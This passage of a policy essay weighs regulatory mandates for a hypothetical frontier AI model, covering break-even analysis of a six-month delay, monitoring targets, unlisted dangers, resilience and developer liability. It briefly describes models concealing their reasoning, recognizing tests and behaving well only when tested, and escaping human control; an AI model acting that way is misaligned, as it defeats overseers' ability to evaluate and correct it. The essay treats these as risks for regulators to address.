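The main objection to a technology-based mandate is that it permits dangers with no known remedy. Nobody knows how to stop the invented model from concealing its reasoning, so no developer has a safeguard that the agency could require. OSHA's benzene limit likewise left a large risk in place because industry could not feasibly go lower. That risk was a known number of leukemia deaths among a limited group of workers, whereas the risk left by a frontier model could be the largest danger it poses.

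A legislature could respond by letting the agency restrict a model when no safeguard works, but that would add a health-based limit to the feasibility mandate. The legislature could also order developers to find a remedy.

### Whether the law could force progress on alignment

Congress got cleaner cars by setting exhaust limits that no production car could meet at the time. A similar law for alignment, the problem of making models reliably do what people intend, would need a target that inspectors can measure, a technology that is nearly ready, and a penalty the government would actually impose.

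Testing a model's alignment is harder than measuring a car's exhaust emissions. The experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were concerned that models may recognize when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests would pass, and a developer facing a deadline might not look hard for signs that it behaves differently elsewhere.

Monitoring is a more promising target. Testers can instruct a model to attempt forbidden tasks and measure how often a monitor catches the attempts. An agency could require monitors to catch 99 percent of them within two years, and forbid any new model that is harder to monitor than the one before. The second requirement is achievable in one sense, because the models before GPT-6 Astra were easier to monitor. Meeting it might require the developer to give up some capability, just as early pollution controls made cars drive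 worse.

Getting a model that is far more capable than people to want the right things is much further from a solution. Gerard and Lave's warning that the law cannot force invention applies here, as it did to California's electric-car mandate in the 1990s. A legal deadline for solving alignment would in practice force the government to either ban the most capable models or back down when the date arrived.

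The government might find it easier to refuse approval to AI developers than it did to carmakers. Refusing to approve a new car engine could have closed a factory, but a developer that cannot release its newest model can keep selling its previous one. The threat of refusal would be weakest if officials feared that another country would take the lead in AI.

### What a delay has to achieve to be worth its cost

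Under a cost-benefit mandate, the agency would compare the $5 billion that a six-month delay forgoes with the harm it prevents. It cannot estimate that harm with any confidence, so it would probably start with a break-even analysis. The delay pays for itself if

cut in the probability of catastrophe × deaths × value of each death avoided ≥ $5 billion

At $13 million for each death avoided, the answer depends almost entirely on how many people the catastrophe would kill.

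| Deaths in the catastrophe | Value of preventing it | Cut in probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $650 million | Impossible |
| 10,000 | $130 billion | 3.8 percentage points |
| 1 million | $13 trillion | 1 in 2,600 |
| 8 billion | $104 quadrillion | 1 in 21 million |

The worst case in the first row is roughly the smallest event that US laws and bills call a catastrophe. Even if the delay were certain to prevent it, the delay would cost more than seven times what it saved. If the worst case is 10,000 deaths, the delay has to cut the probability by 3.8 percentage points, so it cannot be worthwhile unless the probability was at least 3.8% without the delay. If the worst case is the death of everyone, almost any improvement in safety is enough to justify the delay.

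The last figure in the value column is more than 800 times what the world produces in a year, but the break-even does not require anyone to pay it. The question is whether each of 8 billion people would give up about 63 cents to avoid a 1 in 21 million chance of death. Many people in poor countries would pay less than an American would. If the average value were $2 million per life, the delay would have to cut the risk by 1 in 3.2 million to break even. That is a large change, but it is tiny compared with the difference between 10,000 deaths and 8 billion.

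Averaging over several outcomes does not solve this problem. Suppose the agency thinks that the delay would cut the chance of a 10,000-death catastrophe by 1 percentage point and the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million. The first effect is worth $1.3 billion and the second $10.4 billion. The delay passes because of the 1-in-10-million estimate, which is too small for any evidence to distinguish from zero. An official who left extinction out would reject the delay, and neither that official nor one who included it could show that the other was wrong.

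The best argument for a cost-benefit mandate is that it alone among the three requires the agency to count everything lost to a delay, including any lives. If the model would have sped up a medical discovery and 1,000 patients died because of the six-month delay, the cost of the delay would rise from $5 billion to $18 billion. An agency enforcing a ceiling on risk would not count those deaths. The calculation also shows officials what they disagree about, which here is the size of the worst case, not the value placed on a life.

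Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions with this much uncertainty. They mention an alternative, robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. It tests each option against many plausible futures instead of one best estimate. For the invented model, a delay would waste $5 billion in the futures where the danger wasn't real and might save millions of people in some others, so an agency that wanted to avoid the worst regrets would choose the delay. But someone still has to decide which futures are plausible, and a planner who includes extinction will nearly always choose caution.

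### How much spending on AI risk is worthwhile

Economists have also applied cost-benefit analysis to AI risk as a whole. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that such analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters, even without assuming that the interests of future generations should dominate.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) tries to estimate the amount. He starts by noting that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP when facing a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

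Jones's baseline case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable part. After the country has spent *X* years' worth of GDP, the remaining risk in percent is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^*X*

Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. He then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, such as an initial risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the simulations and zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk was very low or the spending did little to reduce it. These figures leave out the welfare of future generations, and including it would raise them.

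These estimates, from a March 2025 draft, seem too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, at his figure of $85,000 in yearly GDP per person. It cuts the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model apparently includes ten years of spending in calculating the drop in risk, but only one year of the consumption people give up to pay for it.

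A simpler calculation is more useful. Spending 1 percent of GDP for one year costs $850 per person, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 12,000. In the baseline case, it would cut the risk by less than half that much. The argument for large spending therefore depends on whether the first safety measures are much more effective than Jones assumed. They could be, because the cheapest measures usually come first and his formula makes no special allowance for them, but nobody has measured how effective they are. The agency has the same problem with the invented model. It can calculate what the six-month delay has to achieve, but it doesn't know what the developer would achieve in that time.

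### Dangers that nobody has listed

A deeper objection applies to any test that needs a probability. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dark Speculation* that analysts usually know what can go wrong and are unsure only how often it will. For example, a regulator reviewing a new drug worries about liver damage, which doctors already know how to recognize and treat. With frontier AI, analysts cannot list all the possible disasters, and they cannot give a meaningful probability to a list when they don't know what is missing from it. If they rely on past incidents, they will assume that future disasters will be like the worst one so far.

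Carpenter and colleagues propose having one group write detailed stories of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the likelihood and cost of each. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. In 2024 it asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Repeating the exercise would gradually reduce the number of disasters nobody had thought of. Writing detailed stories also guards against exaggeration, because a vague fear can seem less likely once somebody has to describe each step.

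This would give the agency a partial estimate. If the catastrophes on the list were enough to justify holding the model, the agency would not need to know about the rest. If they were not, the agency still could not rule out holding it, because the missing dangers might make up the difference.

The objection applies most strongly to a cost-benefit mandate, but it also applies to a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe. A feasibility mandate and a limit on what a model can do mostly avoid it. An agency can require developers to secure their computers and keep a model's reasoning readable without a complete list of the disasters these measures might prevent.

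### A combined mandate for the same model

A statute could use each test where the agency has the information for it. One possible sequence has four steps.

1. The agency decides whether it can reasonably anticipate that the model will contribute to a catastrophe. It does not need proof of harm or a numerical probability.
2. If so, the developer must adopt every safeguard that any developer has shown to work, as far as it can without threatening its survival.
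3. For a short list of dangers with no known remedy, the agency sets limits on capability without considering cost.
4. The agency may demand more, including a longer delay, if it concludes that the benefits justify the costs.

The test results on cyberattacks and pathogens would be enough for the first step. At the second, the developer would have to clean its training data and improve its filters before release, even if that took two months. At the third, the model would exceed a limit on concealed reasoning, and the developer would have to fix the problem or release a less capable model. The agency would reach the fourth step only if the model passed the first three, so a dispute about whether the worst case was 10,000 deaths or 8 billion could not remove the basic protections.

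This looks better than any of the tests alone, but it gives the agency wide discretion over what goes on the list at the third step, much like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has over "adequate protection". An agency under pressure to approve a popular model could decide that concealed reasoning was a minor fault. This would be harder if the agency had to publish the limits before it knew which models would fail them.

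Speed is the more serious problem. The sequence for drinking water can take more than nine years, and a frontier model may be obsolete within a year. The agency would have to set its safeguards and limits in advance for all models and revise them perhaps twice a year, so that only the testing remained once a model was ready. It would also need authority to issue temporary limits before finishing its analysis, as EPA has for urgent threats to drinking water.

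### The case for putting resilience or liability first

No mandate binds a developer outside the agency's jurisdiction. Moonshot published its October model for anyone to download, and an American agency cannot recall the copies. If foreign developers will soon offer the same capabilities as the hypothetical model, delaying its release for six months may achieve little.

This is one reason to put resilience first. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) calls societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. It could mean repairing vulnerable software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and preparing hospitals for an epidemic. These measures help whichever model an attacker uses, even if the attacker uses none. They fit Jackson and colleagues' point that a model's capabilities cause harm only when people misuse them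 and systems are open to attack.

Resilience also changes what a mandate should require. If better defenses reduced the worst case for the invented model from 10,000 deaths to 1,000, a delay would be worth $5 billion only if it cut the probability of catastrophe by at least 38 percentage points, so the agency should probably approve the release. But hospitals and software take years to improve, while a model can gain a dangerous skill in months. Resilience also offers much less protection against a system that escapes human control and adapts to the defenses, or against any disaster too large for a society to recover from.

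Others would rely on liability, making developers pay for the harm their models cause. A developer knows more about its model than any agency does, and if it expects to pay for a disaster, it has a reason to use that knowledge to prevent one. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that American courts could already hold careless developers responsible. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for having no working radio, even though most tugboats had none, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo that was lost. By the same reasoning, a developer could not defend a weak safeguard by showing that its rivals' safeguards were just as weak. Courts could also give voluntary standards legal force by treating them as evidence of what a reasonable developer would do.

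Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is difficult when an attacker used several tools and deleted the records. Kierans and colleagues want developers to document their safety work throughout development, partly so that courts can judge it afterward. They also cite nuclear operators, who are liable for harm that outsiders cause if the operators failed to secure their plants.

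Nuclear law also shows the limits of liability. Since 1957 the Price-Anderson Act has capped what the industry must pay for an accident, originally at the most insurance it could buy. Kierans and colleagues note that capping payments does not limit the damage. Bankruptcy similarly limits what an AI developer would pay. If the hypothetical developer is worth $200 billion, it could pay for a catastrophe that killed 10,000 people, at $13 million each. If a million people died, the developer could pay for only about 1.5 percent of the harm and would have little financial reason to care whether the death toll was one million or ten million.
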